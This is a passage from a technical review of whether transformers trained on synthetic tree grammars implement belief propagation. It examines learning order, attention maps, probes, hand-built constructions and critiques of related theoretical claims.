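The main-text results all come from a single draw of the table $M$. An appendix repeats the root task on three more grammars, with networks trained at each filtering level and tested on full trees. The grammars differ clearly in difficulty, and the networks again behave much as the oracles predict. The result is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one table, although the published check doesn't cover the masked task or uniform inputs.

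The tree always has the same shape, so the network never has to work out which leaves belong together, a large part of the problem in a natural sentence. Because the alphabet has four symbols, each message also has only four numbers, far fewer than the 128 entries in each of the network's vectors. This leaves plenty of room for methods that would be too inefficient on a larger problem.

Most of the comparisons appear only as plots, so it is hard to say how close the matches are. A related experiment gives some idea of what is achievable. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) describes a five-layer next-word transformer trained on $2^{28}$ sentences of 32 symbols from a similar tree grammar. Its loss on held-out sentences is within 0.033 nats per sentence of the optimum given by BP (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms). The average divergence is therefore about 0.001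 nats per symbol, compared with 0.019 on the better inputs for the network that ignored one leaf in the three-leaf example. This is only a rough guide, because the grammars differ and the transformer was tested on its training distribution.

### Other exact methods

Garnier-Brun and colleagues describe their results as evidence of "an equivalence in computation" to exact inference. In a summary for general readers, they write more cautiously that the networks "begin to approximate" BP. The output tests support the cautious version as a statement about the function the networks compute. Across the full range of sequences the researchers tried, the networks compute something close to $\mathrm{BP}_k$ for the level they trained on.

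They don't show that the networks pass messages. For this grammar, a simple method gets the same answers without passing any. To predict a hidden leaf in a full tree, the method puts each of the four symbols in the gap in turn. Each choice gives a complete sequence with exactly one tree above it. The method multiplies the probability of that tree's root by the probabilities of its 15 productions, then rescales the four results to add up to 1.

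For each candidate, this procedure works with one definite symbol at every node and a running product, so it never forms a belief about an internal node. It also takes little computation, because the four trees can differ only along the path from the hidden leaf to the root, and only four of the 15 productions need recomputing. Garnier-Brun and colleagues themselves design a four-layer transformer by hand that uses yet another recursion with the same result as BP.

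On filtered test data, such a method would lose exactly as much accuracy as $\mathrm{BP}_0$, and on uniformly random sequences it would show the same unfounded preferences. Harder or stranger test sequences wouldn't distinguish it from $\mathrm{BP}_0$, so the remaining evidence has to come from inside the network.

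## Inside the tree-trained network: order of learning, attention maps and probes

To find out how a network reaches its answers, Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained one to predict masked leaves of full trees and repeatedly compared its predictions during training with those of the oracles from $\mathrm{BP}_4$ to $\mathrm{BP}_0$. They also plotted where attention goes in each layer of the finished networks and trained probes on the activations.

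### The order of learning

Each step from $\mathrm{BP}_4$ to $\mathrm{BP}_0$ doubles the size of the blocks of leaves within which the oracle uses correlations. The oracle that best matches a partly trained network therefore shows the block size up to which the network has learned to use correlations.

The network's predictions align first with $\mathrm{BP}_4$, then with $\mathrm{BP}_3$, and so on down to $\mathrm{BP}_0$. Its accuracy on full trees rises in steps, and the filtered test sets help to show what it learns at each one. Filtering at level 1 or 2 doesn't change the distribution of leaves within a block of four, so a network that uses only those blocks scores the same on full trees, level-1 data and level-2 data. Once it starts to use correlations between neighbouring blocks of four, its accuracy rises on full trees and level-1 data. Level-2 data lack those correlations, so its accuracy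 there falls below its accuracy on the other two.

Root classifiers go through similar stages in about 41,000 weight updates, compared with about eight million on the masked task. Evidence has a shorter distance to travel when the target is the root label, since a leaf is four links from the root but eight from any leaf in the other half of the tree.

A bottom-up order is consistent with the network assembling BP's upward sweep one level at a time. But these comparisons still use only the network's outputs, and the order has a simpler explanation. Nearby leaves have stronger correlations, which take less data to distinguish from noise, so any learner that picks up strong correlations before weak ones would learn in the same order. Garnier-Brun and colleagues give this signal-to-noise explanation themselves.

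Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta (2026) found in *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages* that the staircase also depends on the grammar. They used trees with four leaves, and a two-layer transformer predicts the fourth symbol from the first three. In their grammars any parent can produce any pair, and one parameter controls how unequal the probabilities are. A sparse grammar puts almost all the probability on a few pairs, while a dense one spreads it over many.

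On dense grammars, the network first learns to use the third symbol, which is the fourth one's sibling, in a time proportional to the alphabet size $V$. Learning to use the other two symbols takes a time proportional to $V^3$, so the plateau between the two stages widens as the alphabet grows. On sparse grammars there is no plateau, and the network learns to use all three symbols in a single stage, in a time proportional to $\sqrt V$.

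Both kinds of network reach the lowest possible loss, so a network can arrive at exact inference with or without visible stages. The staircase is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned BP. The grammar of Garnier-Brun and colleagues has too few symbols, only four, to be classed as dense or sparse, because that distinction depends on how the number of rules in use grows with the alphabet.

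In *Unraveling Syntax*, Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2025) split hand-designed grammars into subgrammars, the parts that generate particular phrases, and find that small transformers improve on all of them in parallel. This looks like the opposite of staged learning. They note that, unlike in earlier work on staged learning, their grammars allow recursion and their networks predict every symbol instead of only the last, but they leave the conflict unresolved.

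The second difference can't be the whole explanation, because the five-layer network in *Deep Latents, Long Memory* also predicts every symbol, and its loss still falls in stages. The loss plateaus at the values expected of a model that accounts only for subtrees up to a certain depth. Part of the conflict may come from the definitions. Several of the subgrammars that Schulz and colleagues track appear side by side in the same sentence, and a network that learns a tree level by level would also learn neighbouring subtrees of the same height in parallel.

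### Where attention goes

Garnier-Brun and colleagues average the attention weights over 10,000 input sequences and plot one $16\times16$ map per layer, for networks trained on the masked task at each filtering level.

At $k=4$ the attention maps are nearly uniform. This is reasonable because the leaves are then independent given the root and form no groups. The network only has to add up the evidence from all of them, and a uniform average of log-probabilities is their sum divided by a constant. At $k=3$ attention concentrates on nearest neighbours, and as $k$ decreases further, blocks of about $2^{4-k}$ positions appear. The maps for $k=1$ and $k=0$ look alike because the two trees have the same shape, with the root joined to two halves, and differ only in the probabilities at the top.

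The networks for $k=0$ and $k=1$ also combine nearby symbols in early layers and more distant ones in later layers. BP must combine information in this order as it moves up the tree, because it has to infer the contents of each block of four before it can combine two such blocks.

Root classifiers show blocks of the same sizes, but without a clear pattern from one layer to the next. This is probably because a root classifier's readout uses all 16 positions, so the network can spread the calculation over positions and layers in many ways. The readout in the masked task uses only one position, which leaves fewer ways to do this.

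The clean maps give BP only limited support, because they show where information travels but not what the network computes from it. They rule out a network that ignores the tree and mixes all positions evenly in every layer. But the blocks come from correlations in the data, and any method that exploits those correlations has to move information within the same blocks. This includes the method that tries each of the four symbols in the gap and multiplies the production probabilities.

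Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) give a stronger reason for caution in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*. They study sequences of balanced brackets, where the textbook algorithm keeps a stack of the brackets still open. They prove that a two-layer transformer can predict optimally without the attention pattern this algorithm suggests, in which each position attends to the last unmatched opening bracket. Attention in the second layer can even be uniform. In essence, it is enough that the contributions of a matched pair cancel, because a closed pair doesn't affect what comes next.

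Ordinary training also produces such networks. Transformers of various architectures that predicted the closing brackets almost perfectly typically had no stack-like attention pattern. The untidy attention maps of the root classifiers therefore don't count against BP, and the tidy maps of the masked networks support it only modestly.

### Reading ancestors from the activations

Probes give more direct evidence of what the network computes. Garnier-Brun and colleagues froze a four-layer network trained on full trees and attached readouts after each layer. Each readout has two layers and 64 hidden units, and is trained on $2^{14}$ examples to predict an ancestor of a leaf from the vector at that leaf's position. If the network climbs one level of the tree per layer, the leaf's parent should be predictable from the vector after the first layer, its grandparent after the second, and so on up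 to the root after the fourth.

The results roughly follow this pattern. Accuracy is high for ancestors up to about the level that corresponds to the probed layer, and falls for higher ones. The next level can also be partly predicted, which Garnier-Brun and colleagues attribute to the readout, since its two layers are enough to compute one level on their own.

This raises the usual worry that the probe computes the ancestors itself instead of reading them from the network's activations. A block of four leaves has only 256 possible patterns, and a probe with 64 hidden units might well learn which grandparent goes with each. But the root depends on all 16 leaves, which have far too many possible patterns for a probe to learn as a lookup table from 16,384 examples.

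The first control is a comparison between layers. If every layer only held the leaves in some form and the readout did the parsing, identical readouts should do about equally well on all layers that have access to the same leaves. Attention can reach the whole sequence from the first layer on, yet the readouts can recover the higher ancestors only from later layers. However, readouts might also fail on an early layer because it has not yet collected the distant leaves.

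Garnier-Brun and colleagues partly address that gap with another control, in which they probed the last layer of networks trained on filtered data. These networks also have four layers, but their training doesn't require them to reconstruct the levels of the tree that filtering removed. The probes again fail on those levels. The last layer of the $k=2$ network supports about the same ancestor predictions as the second layer of the full-tree network, and both have combined information within blocks of four leaves. The $k=2$ network still has to collect evidence from distant leaves, because every leaf carries information about the root, so a lack of information from other blocks is unlikely to be the only reason the probes fail. A further control trains the probes on only two positions, which limits what they can learn about the grammar from their own training.

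*Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside-Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) connects the probes to the order of learning. In Parley's grammars a symbol can produce two or three children, so the shape of the tree varies, and the network predicts the last symbol of a sentence. The loss again falls in stages, and its plateaus match the values computed for inside-outside with only the lower levels of rules. Parley probed one checkpoint per stage, and each drop in the loss coincided with a new hidden symbol becoming readable.

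These probes are linear, so they have much less capacity to parse the sentence themselves. A hidden symbol is also more likely to be part of the calculation if it becomes readable just when the predictions start to reflect it than if it was readable all along.

Fine-tuning also provides some practical evidence that the network encodes the ancestors in a usable form. Garnier-Brun and colleagues took the layers of a network trained on masked leaves, without root labels, and trained it further to classify roots. It needed far fewer labelled sequences than a network that started from random weights.

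Still, the tree probes test only part of what BP computes. They predict an ancestor's symbol and are scored on accuracy, whereas a BP message is a probability distribution over symbols. In a full tree with all its leaves visible, the upward messages are certain, so predicting the symbol is equivalent to predicting the message. When the evidence leaves several symbols possible, the two tasks differ, and a probe could succeed by naming the most likely symbol even if the activations held no usable probabilities.

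BP also shares the upward messages with alternative methods. To predict a masked leaf, both BP and the method that tries out four symbols need the parent of every fully visible pair and the top symbol of every fully visible block. They differ in the downward pass from the root to the masked leaf, where BP forms a belief about each hidden symbol and the other method keeps a separate product for each candidate. Probes for these downward beliefs would be more informative, but the study didn't include any.

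### Layers and levels need not pair off

The four-layer network seems to assign one level of the tree to each layer, but it doesn't have to. Root classifiers with three layers do about as well as those with four. Garnier-Brun and colleagues didn't run the same comparison on the masked task, where the layers are easiest to interpret, but they suggest that three layers should be enough there too because the readout can do some of the combining.

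The networks have enough capacity to process more than one level of the tree per layer. Each feed-forward layer has 2,048 hidden units, eight for every possible pattern of four symbols. If attention delivers four symbols in a distinguishable form, one layer could in principle process two levels. This would be impractical with an alphabet of a few hundred symbols, so the small alphabet makes the number of layers a particularly weak constraint.

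Later experiments give mixed results. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* studies a five-layer network trained on a five-level tree, using regression to split each activation into contributions from the tree's 63 nodes. In the first layer, the second position switches from representing its own symbol to representing the parent of the first pair. In the second layer, the fourth position switches to representing the lowest common ancestor of the first four symbols. The third layer continues this pattern but already contains part of what one would expect in the fourth, and from there on the layers match the tree's levels less closely.

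Parley finds that in three-layer networks trained on a fixed three-level tree, a linear probe after layer $k$ predicts the last symbol as well as knowledge of $k$ levels of rules allows. This match between layers and levels disappears when the tree shape varies. In networks with six or twelve layers, the most abstract hidden symbol becomes readable around the middle layers, and the remaining layers gradually improve the prediction. Three-layer networks never reached the optimum on this task, even after about ten million training steps.

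BP may therefore describe the order of the network's computations better than it describes where in the network they happen. Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make this testable in *A theory of platonic representations in language models* by constructing a theoretical network whose successive layers hold successive BP messages. Predicting the next word on a four-level tree takes this network seven steps, four of them downward.

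They then compare the theoretical network with trained eight-layer transformers on pairs of synthetic languages that share their upper grammar rules. In both, a sentence and its translation have the most similar representations in the middle layers, where BP would hold the shared hidden symbols. Adding layers to the transformer stretches this similarity profile over the greater depth. The BP-based theory predicted the profile's shape, though the agreement is approximate and one similarity score per layer is a coarse summary of a network.

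### Changing the activations

Garnier-Brun and colleagues show a state match, at least for the identities of the ancestors. They do not test for a causal match, since they report no experiment in which they change activations and observe the effect on the output.

The tree grammar is well suited to the missing test, an interchange intervention. Suppose the first leaf is masked. BP summarises leaves 5 to 8 in one message about the symbol at the top of their block, which should be available after the second layer. The intervention would replace the activations at those four positions with the ones from another sequence. BP predicts a specific change in the probabilities for the first leaf if the two blocks have different top symbols, and no change if they have different leaves but the same top symbol.

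Passing both tests would show that the later layers depend on the block only through its top symbol. It wouldn't rule out the method of trying four symbols, which uses the same summary. To rule that method out, the experimenter would have to find and change one of the downward beliefs.

*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind on a simpler problem, in which a hidden cause influences several visible variables. After the network received one of these variables, the experimenters shifted its activations along the direction that represents its belief about the cause. If the network uses this belief, the shift should change both its estimate of the cause and its prediction for the other variables, in the proportions that Bayes's rule requires. The outputs shifted together in this way. This makes it plausible that a transformer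 can use a represented belief as a probabilistic algorithm would, but the problem has no deep tree in which messages have to pass through several levels.

*H-Probes* (2026), a study of how language models represent depth and distance in trees, warns that an intervention can have an effect because the altered direction is correlated with the variable that the network uses. Ancestors at neighbouring levels of a tree are correlated, so changing the supposed code for a grandparent may also change the code for a parent. The test sequences should therefore include pairs that share either the parent or the grandparent symbol and differ in the other.

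## Hand-built transformers, and the claim that every transformer already does this

On a tree with four levels, ordinary BP takes about eight steps to predict a masked leaf, four up to the root and four back down. The networks that Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained have only four layers, and positions can exchange information only once per layer, so it is not obvious that a network of this size could run BP at all. One way to find out is to choose the weights by hand and check whether the resulting network computes the right marginals.

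Such a construction proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Training only adjusts random initial weights to reduce the loss, and many other settings of the weights may give the same predictions. The construction still shows that the network is large enough, and it suggests what researchers might find inside a trained one.

### Belief propagation in four layers

The construction by Garnier-Brun and colleagues needs one attention head per layer and as many layers as the tree has levels. An earlier construction by Zhao and colleagues implements the inside-outside algorithm, which handles an unknown tree, and uses twice as many layers as the sentence has words.

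Let $\ell$ be the number of levels, $q$ the size of the alphabet, and $t$ the number of levels that the network has climbed so far. The running vector at leaf $i$ has four parts:

| Part | Entries | Content |
|---|---|---|
| $\nu_i^{(t)}$ | $q$ | Upward message about the leaf's ancestor at level $t$ |
| $\bar\nu_i^{(t)}$ | $q$ | Upward message from the sibling of that ancestor |
| $R_i^{(t)}$ | $q^2$ | Extra memory that replaces the downward pass |
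| Position | $\ell$ | Left and right turns on the path from the root, as $+1$ and $-1$ |

This adds up to $q^2+2q+\ell$ entries, or 28 for the tree with four symbols and four levels. The trained networks had 128.

Attention retrieves the sibling's message using only the position entries. The score between two leaves is highest if their paths from the root are the same down to the current level and then split. Multiplying the scores by a large constant makes the softmax put nearly all its weight on the leaves below the sibling. The first of 16 leaves attends to leaf 2 in the first layer, leaves 3 and 4 in the second, leaves 5 to 8 in the third, and leaves 9 to 16 in the fourth. All the leaves below the sibling hold the same message about it, so averaging them returns that message unchanged.

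The feed-forward layer then has to carry out BP's usual upward step, which adds up the products $\nu_i^{(t)}(b)\,\bar\nu_i^{(t)}(c)$ with the production probabilities $M_{abc}$ as weights. (If the ancestor is a right child, $b$ and $c$ swap places in $M$.) A feed-forward layer cannot multiply two of its inputs directly, but it can approximate a square with straight-line pieces, and squares are enough:

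$$xy=\tfrac12\left[(x+y)^2-x^2-y^2\right].$$

With four symbols, this step needs 24 different squares, one for each of the eight message entries and one for each of the 16 sums. The trained networks had 2,048 hidden units per layer, which is more than enough for the approximation.

### Replacing the downward pass

The downward pass is harder because ordinary BP can start it only after reaching the root, when the four layers are already used up. The construction avoids this by reordering the multiplications.

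Once the sibling's message is known, a $q\times q$ matrix describes the link between the leaf's ancestor at level $t$, with value $h$, and that ancestor's parent, with value $b$. For a left child it is

$$A^{(t)}_{bh}=\sum_k M_{bhk}\,\bar\nu_i^{(t)}(k).$$

Let $p_0$ be the distribution of the root. The marginal of the masked leaf is then proportional to the product $p_0A^{(\ell-1)}\cdots A^{(1)}A^{(0)}$. BP evaluates this product from the left, starting at the root, and only has to store $q$ numbers at a time. But matrix multiplication gives the same result in either direction, and the matrices become available from the right, as the network climbs. The construction therefore builds up the product as it goes:

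$$R^{(t+1)}=A^{(t)}R^{(t)},\qquad R^{(0)}=I,\qquad \mu_i(a)\;\propto\sum_b p_0(b)\,R^{(\ell)}_{ba}.$$

The entry $R^{(t)}_{ba}$ is proportional to the probability that the masked leaf is $a$ and the other leaves in its block have their observed values, given that the symbol at the top of the block is $b$. Garnier-Brun and colleagues treat the first layer as a special case, but starting from the identity matrix $I$ gives the same result and lets one rule cover all layers. Storing $R^{(t)}$ takes $q^2$ memory entries, or 10,000 for an alphabet of 100 symbols.

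A tree with two levels and two symbols illustrates the recursion. As in the earlier two-leaf example, a parent of 0 produces (0, 0) with probability 0.8 and (1, 1) with probability 0.2, and a parent of 1 produces (0, 1) with probability 0.8 and (1, 0) with probability 0.2. The first leaf is masked and the other three are 0, 0 and 1. The last two leaves can only come from a parent of 1.

| Candidate for the masked leaf | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | Prediction |
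|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Parent 0, weight 0.8 | Root 1, weight 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0.941 |
| 1 | Parent 1, weight 0.2 | Root 0, weight 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0.059 |

The predictions are the exact BP marginals, assuming that both root values are equally likely. The table also shows that, for each candidate, the network tracks one definite ancestor and a running product of probabilities. This is the method of trying each symbol in the gap, the earlier example of an exact method that passes no messages down the tree. BP and this method coincide whenever a full tree has only one masked leaf, because each sibling message is then certain and every column of $R$ has a single non-zero entry. If the sibling messages are uncertain, the columns have more non-zero entries and the recursion sums over several possible ancestors.

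On its downward pass, ordinary BP would form a belief about the hidden parent of the first two leaves. Based on evidence from the other half of the tree, that parent has a 0.8 probability of being 0. The hand-built network's designers present it as an implementation of BP, but this belief appears nowhere in it, so a probe for the belief would presumably fail. Researchers who probe for downward beliefs should therefore decide beforehand whether to count the reordered calculation as BP.

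The construction is also idealised in some respects. Its final vector holds probabilities, but the output softmax of a trained network takes their logarithms, so the last feed-forward layer would also have to approximate a logarithm. For filtered data, where the root has $2^k$ children, the last layer must combine all $2^k$ messages at once, and Garnier-Brun and colleagues only sketch this change. A single head would deliver the average of the messages from the other blocks, which doesn't determine their product. Averaging the logarithms of the messages would work, but the sketch doesn't include this step. The omission matters somewhat because filtered data are the case in which the network has to combine uncertain evidence.

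Garnier-Brun and colleagues claim that the trained attention maps and the order in which ancestors become readable are compatible with the construction. They also say that the construction is not an exact account of what their trained networks compute. They separated position from content in the vector to make it easy to interpret, and nothing in training enforces that separation.

### The claim that every transformer runs belief propagation

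Coppola (2026), in *Transformers are Bayesian Networks*, makes the much stronger claim that no training is needed. A Bayesian network is a graphical model with directed links. The claim covers "sigmoid transformers", whose feed-forward layers use the function $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$, which turns log-odds into a probability. Its inverse, the logit, turns a probability $m$ into the log-odds $\log\frac{m}{1-m}$.

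According to the main theorem, every sigmoid transformer runs one round of weighted loopy BP per layer, whatever its weights $W$ are. ("Loopy" means that the graph may contain loops.) The graph $G(W)$ has one variable for each position in the sequence. The attention weights define its links, and the feed-forward weights $w_0$, $w_1$ and $b$ define its factors. A position collects the beliefs $m_0$ and $m_1$ from two neighbours and computes

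$$\sigma\big(w_0\,\mathrm{logit}(m_0)+w_1\,\mathrm{logit}(m_1)+b\big).$$

With $w_0=w_1=1$ and $b=0$, this correctly combines two independent pieces of evidence about a binary variable. Two beliefs of 0.82 combine to give 0.954, as happens at the root of the three-leaf tree.

A second theorem gives explicit weights that are supposed to run exact BP on any graph of binary variables in which each factor links two variables. A third states that a sigmoid transformer that produces exact marginals on such graphs must have these weights. Coppola reports proofs of all three in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. A proof checker guarantees only that a theorem follows from its definitions, so the definitions still need examining.

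Coppola calls the proof of the main theorem "definitional", because $G(W)$ is built so that BP on it matches the transformer's computation. Coppola anticipates the objection that this makes the theorem trivial, and replies that the correspondence between the parts is a discovery because nobody designed the transformer as BP. In this correspondence, attention gathers the neighbours' beliefs, the residual stream holds them side by side, and the feed-forward layer combines them.

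This correspondence can't help decide what a network has learned. The theorem explicitly includes networks with random weights. It would also include a sigmoid network that ignores one of the leaves in the three-leaf tree, or one that has memorised its training set. Each would run BP on the graph that its own weights define, so no prediction, however wrong, could count against the claim. The experiments on trees test whether a network's predictions match BP on the graph that generated the data, and undertrained networks fail that test.

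The notation $G(W)$ also makes the graph look more stable than it is. Attention weights depend on the input, so the links change from one sequence to the next. They also change from layer to layer, and successive layers usually have different feed-forward weights. BP normally repeats its updates on one fixed graph, which is why its messages can converge.

### Checking the exact construction

The second theorem is easier to test because it concerns a factor graph specified in advance. The theorem's weights give each node a vector of eight entries, four of which hold the factor table. One attention head copies the first neighbour's belief into the vector, and a second copies the other neighbour's. The feed-forward layer then combines the two beliefs as above.

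The update rule in Coppola multiplies messages as BP does, but it leaves out the weighted sum over the factor table, so it never uses the table. All beliefs start at 0.5, and combining 0.5 with 0.5 gives 0.5. Without evidence, every belief stays at 0.5 whatever the tables contain.

The general version, with adjustable $w_0$, $w_1$ and $b$, doesn't fix this, because no single weight is right for all beliefs. On a link where the two variables differ with probability 0.1, as in the three-leaf tree, a belief of 0.6 on one side becomes 0.58 on the other, which multiplies its log-odds by 0.80. The multiplier is 0.69 for a belief of 0.9 and 0.46 for a belief of 0.99.

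The rule in the paper also differs from BP because it passes on whole beliefs, including what the recipient itself sent, which BP leaves out. The vector layout is inconsistent too, since the two heads write the neighbours' beliefs into entries that the paper elsewhere assigns to the factor table and the node type.

A standard feed-forward layer can't do even the combining step exactly. It receives beliefs and would first have to compute their log-odds. The paper defines the layer as a matrix, a sigmoid, a second matrix and another sigmoid. The first sigmoid's outputs lie between 0 and 1, so the second matrix can only produce values within fixed limits, but log-odds grow without limit as a belief approaches certainty. A layer of this type can approximate the rule over a limited range of beliefs, but it can't implement it exactly for all of them.

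This also limits the uniqueness theorem. Among functions of the form $\sigma(w_0\,\mathrm{logit}(m_0)+w_1\,\mathrm{logit}(m_1)+b)$, only the one with $w_0=w_1=1$ and $b=0$ combines independent evidence correctly for all inputs. An ordinary feed-forward layer doesn't have this form, so the theorem doesn't show that a layer with accurate outputs must contain the same internal quantities.

A more modest part of the paper does make predictions that researchers could test in trained networks. Coppola expects a transformer that reasons over a structured knowledge base to have attention heads that match a single index entry and copy a single belief, and feed-forward layers that add log-odds.

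### An experiment with two variables

Coppola also trained a transformer, and presents the result as evidence that gradient descent finds the BP weights. The dataset contains 20,000 random factor graphs, each with two binary variables $x$ and $y$ and one factor between them. The four entries in each factor's table are drawn independently and uniformly between 0.05 and 1. The network has two layers with two heads each, and was trained on 18,000 graphs to output the two marginals. Its mean absolute error on the other 2,000 was 0.00075.

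The paper gives the network's size as about 5,000 parameters, which doesn't fit the stated width of 32. At that width, the attention matrices of two standard layers alone contain 8,192 weights. The result doesn't depend on the exact size, but the discrepancy makes it harder to judge how small a network suffices.

The accuracy is good, but the task is very easy. Let $f_{ij}$ be the table entry for $x=i$ and $y=j$. Nothing is observed, so the targets are

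$$P(x=1)=\frac{f_{10}+f_{11}}{f_{00}+f_{01}+f_{10}+f_{11}},\qquad P(y=1)=\frac{f_{01}+f_{11}}{f_{00}+f_{01}+f_{10}+f_{11}}.$$

If the entries $f_{00},f_{01},f_{10},f_{11}$ are 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.3, for example, the answers are 1.2/2 = 0.6 and 0.9/2 = 0.45. BP gives the same answers because its factor messages are exactly such sums. But with a single factor, BP doesn't have to pass any message further or combine it with another. A network can solve the task by approximating two ratios of sums, and 18,000 examples are plenty for learning a smooth function of four numbers.

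The experiment counts against the claim that training found the weights of the exact construction. As described, those weights would leave both beliefs at 0.5 on every graph. The trained network must have used the factor table, which the construction's update ignores.

The held-out graphs come from the same distribution as the training graphs. The paper doesn't report results with all four entries multiplied by ten, which would be a simple out-of-distribution test because the correct answers stay the same. It also doesn't report results on chains of three or more variables, which would be a better test because the network would have to pass messages on.

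The trained network also used ReLU, which sets negative entries to zero, instead of the sigmoid. Coppola acknowledges that the network's internal quantities need not correspond to those of BP. The theorems therefore don't cover the only trained network in the BP part of the paper.

The paper also reports 500 trials that compared BP's marginals with exact ones on five types of small graphs with loops. These trials measured the accuracy of BP itself and did not involve a trained transformer.

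### Attention as an average of best guesses

A different argument for a similar conclusion comes from Fu (2026), in *Neural Expectation-Maximization and Meta-Models*, who relates attention to max-product BP. This variant replaces the sums in BP with maxima, so it looks for the most likely values and doesn't compute marginals. Fu approximates each message by a bell-shaped curve around its peak. If $z_j$ is the peak of the message from position $j$ and $\alpha_j$ measures how narrow the curve is, the product of all the curves peaks at

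$$z=\frac{\sum_j\alpha_j z_j}{\sum_j\alpha_j}.$$

This is a weighted average, like the output of attention. Fu identifies $\alpha_j$ with the exponential of the attention score and $z_j$ with the value vector.

The derivation explains how averaging could replace multiplication. But the average keeps only the location of the peak and discards the total $\sum_j\alpha_j$, which measures how certain the combined belief is. Two messages that agree therefore give the same $z$ as one of them alone, which loses the gain in certainty from agreement that the three-leaf tree illustrated.

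The derivation also assumes that transformers implicitly perform inference on graphs with pairwise factors. Its evidence comes from clustering the final-layer vectors of four pretrained models, where words that form a phrase tend to group together. That would be unsurprising under almost any account of how language models work. Fu leaves the more relevant test, comparing attention maps with known graphs in synthetic tasks, to future work.

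### What a guarantee about learning covers

A construction can also be one step in a proof about learning. *Transformer-Based Masked Diffusion Models Provably Learn Distributions with Latent Structure* (Wu and Cai, 2026) gives such a proof for masked diffusion models, which generate a sequence by starting with every position masked and filling in several at a time. The transformer learns to predict the masked symbols from the visible ones, with anywhere from one to all of the positions masked. This is harder than the single-mask task on trees because masking many positions makes many of the messages uncertain.

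The data model is a mixture of $R$ hidden Markov trees, which are HMMs whose hidden states form a tree instead of a chain. Each hidden state has $J$ possible values. The network is trained on $n$ sequences of length $L$ over an alphabet of $V$ symbols, without access to the trees or their parameters.

The quantity that Wu and Cai bound is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the exact marginals and the network's predictions. When the data come exactly from such a mixture, its expected value is at most

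$$C\,\frac{K}{n}\times(\text{logarithmic factors}),\qquad K=R\big[LJ(J+V)+J^3\big],$$

where $C$ is a constant. If the data only resemble such a mixture, a further term measures the mismatch. The important feature is that $K$ grows polynomially. For one tree with 16 positions, four symbols and four hidden states, $K$ is 576, while the number of possible sequences is about 4.3 billion. A learner that needed to see every sequence would have no chance, and one that exploits the tree structure might need relatively few.

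The bound describes how the amount of data required scales, but it is far too loose to predict the outcome of an experiment. The logarithmic factors in the proof amount to the twentieth power of $\log(enLVJR)$, which exceeds $10^{25}$ with $2^{18}$ training sequences and the sizes above.

More important for the question of algorithms, the theorem concerns only the network with the lowest possible training loss among all networks of a prescribed size with a limited number of non-zero weights. Wu and Cai assume that someone has found this network and leave open how actual training methods behave. The result therefore describes how much data suffices once the optimisation problem is solved. It also concerns an average over the data distribution, so it does not cover shifted test data.

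The theorem also doesn't identify the algorithm. Wu and Cai show that a good network exists by building one by hand, and for general trees it uses parallel tree contraction instead of the usual two sweeps of BP. This method repeatedly removes many nodes at once and folds their contribution into their neighbours, then reverses these steps to recover the marginals. Removing a node in the middle of a chain merges two links into a single matrix, the same reordering of products as in the four-layer construction.

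Each round removes at least a quarter of the remaining nodes, so a chain of 1,000 hidden states takes at most 26 rounds and the same number in reverse. The forward-backward algorithm takes 999 steps in each direction. For shallow trees, Wu and Cai give a second construction that, unlike the first, passes messages up and down the tree. Both constructions lead to the same type of guarantee, and the network with the lowest training loss might use either method or neither.

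For other tasks, some proofs follow the training process. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) calculates how the gradient of the loss acts on individual parameters as a transformer learns to search a graph. *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn a Class of Teacher Models* (2026) tracks the weights across updates as a transformer learns to imitate another model. A similar analysis for BP would have to show that gradient descent, starting from random weights, reaches a network that passes messages, not just one that gives the same answers.

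## Next-word prediction on artificial grammars: two algorithms for one answer

A transformer trained to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial grammar can learn either of two exact algorithms, which give the same probabilities. One is belief propagation with an upward and a downward pass. The other makes the same upward pass and then computes the probabilities in a single step. Researchers have found signs of each inside trained networks.

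These experiments grew out of earlier studies of whether transformers parse. Zhao and colleagues asked whether a network the size of BERT could run the inside-outside algorithm on English. A grammar taken from a standard collection of parsed English sentences has about 1,600 abstract symbols. With that grammar, their exact construction needs about 50 layers, 1,600 attention heads per layer and vectors with 80,000 entries to parse 25-word sentences, far more than BERT has. Most of the symbols are rare, so an approximation can keep just 20 phrase symbols and 45 word categories. This reduces the width to 15 heads per layer and vectors with 1,000 entries, close to BERT's, but the approximation still needs 50 layers and BERT has 12. It also lowers the parsing score from 78.8 to 71.3 out of 100.

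Zhao and colleagues also trained networks on sentences from such a grammar. Probes of the activations recovered approximate parse trees and the marginal probabilities that the inside-outside algorithm assigns to spans of words.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied next-word prediction on grammars whose sentences can be hundreds of symbols long. In their networks, attention links the current position to the ends of the nearest completed phrases, even when those are hundreds of symbols back. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to dynamic programming, which solves a long span by combining stored solutions for shorter ones, as the inside-outside algorithm does. The attention pattern is consistent with dynamic programming, but it doesn't show what the network computes from the phrases it attends to.

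Khalighinejad, Liu and Wiseman (2023) report a less favourable result in *Approximating CKY with Transformers*. CKY is the variant of the inside recursion that finds the most likely parse tree, and they trained transformers to output that tree directly. On real English sentences, the transformers did about as well as a comparable parser that runs CKY, and were about twice as fast. On randomly generated grammars, they did worse as the grammars became more ambiguous, even though the training and test sentences came from the same grammar. Khalighinejad et al. conclude that the networks were probably not running anything like CKY.

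The three results are compatible because the tasks differ. If a sentence has two almost equally likely trees, picking the more likely one depends on a small difference in probability, which may hardly affect word prediction. Still, ambiguity makes parsing hard, and the later experiments control it carefully.

### The random hierarchy model

Most of these experiments use the random hierarchy model, a family of grammars simple enough for exact calculations. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues, 2025) defines it on a tree with $L$ levels in which every node has $s$ children. Each level has an alphabet of $v$ symbols, and each symbol has $m$ equally likely production rules. The experimenter draws the rules at random but never assigns the same group of children to two parents, so the children always identify their parent.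 The tree shape is fixed, which makes BP exact.

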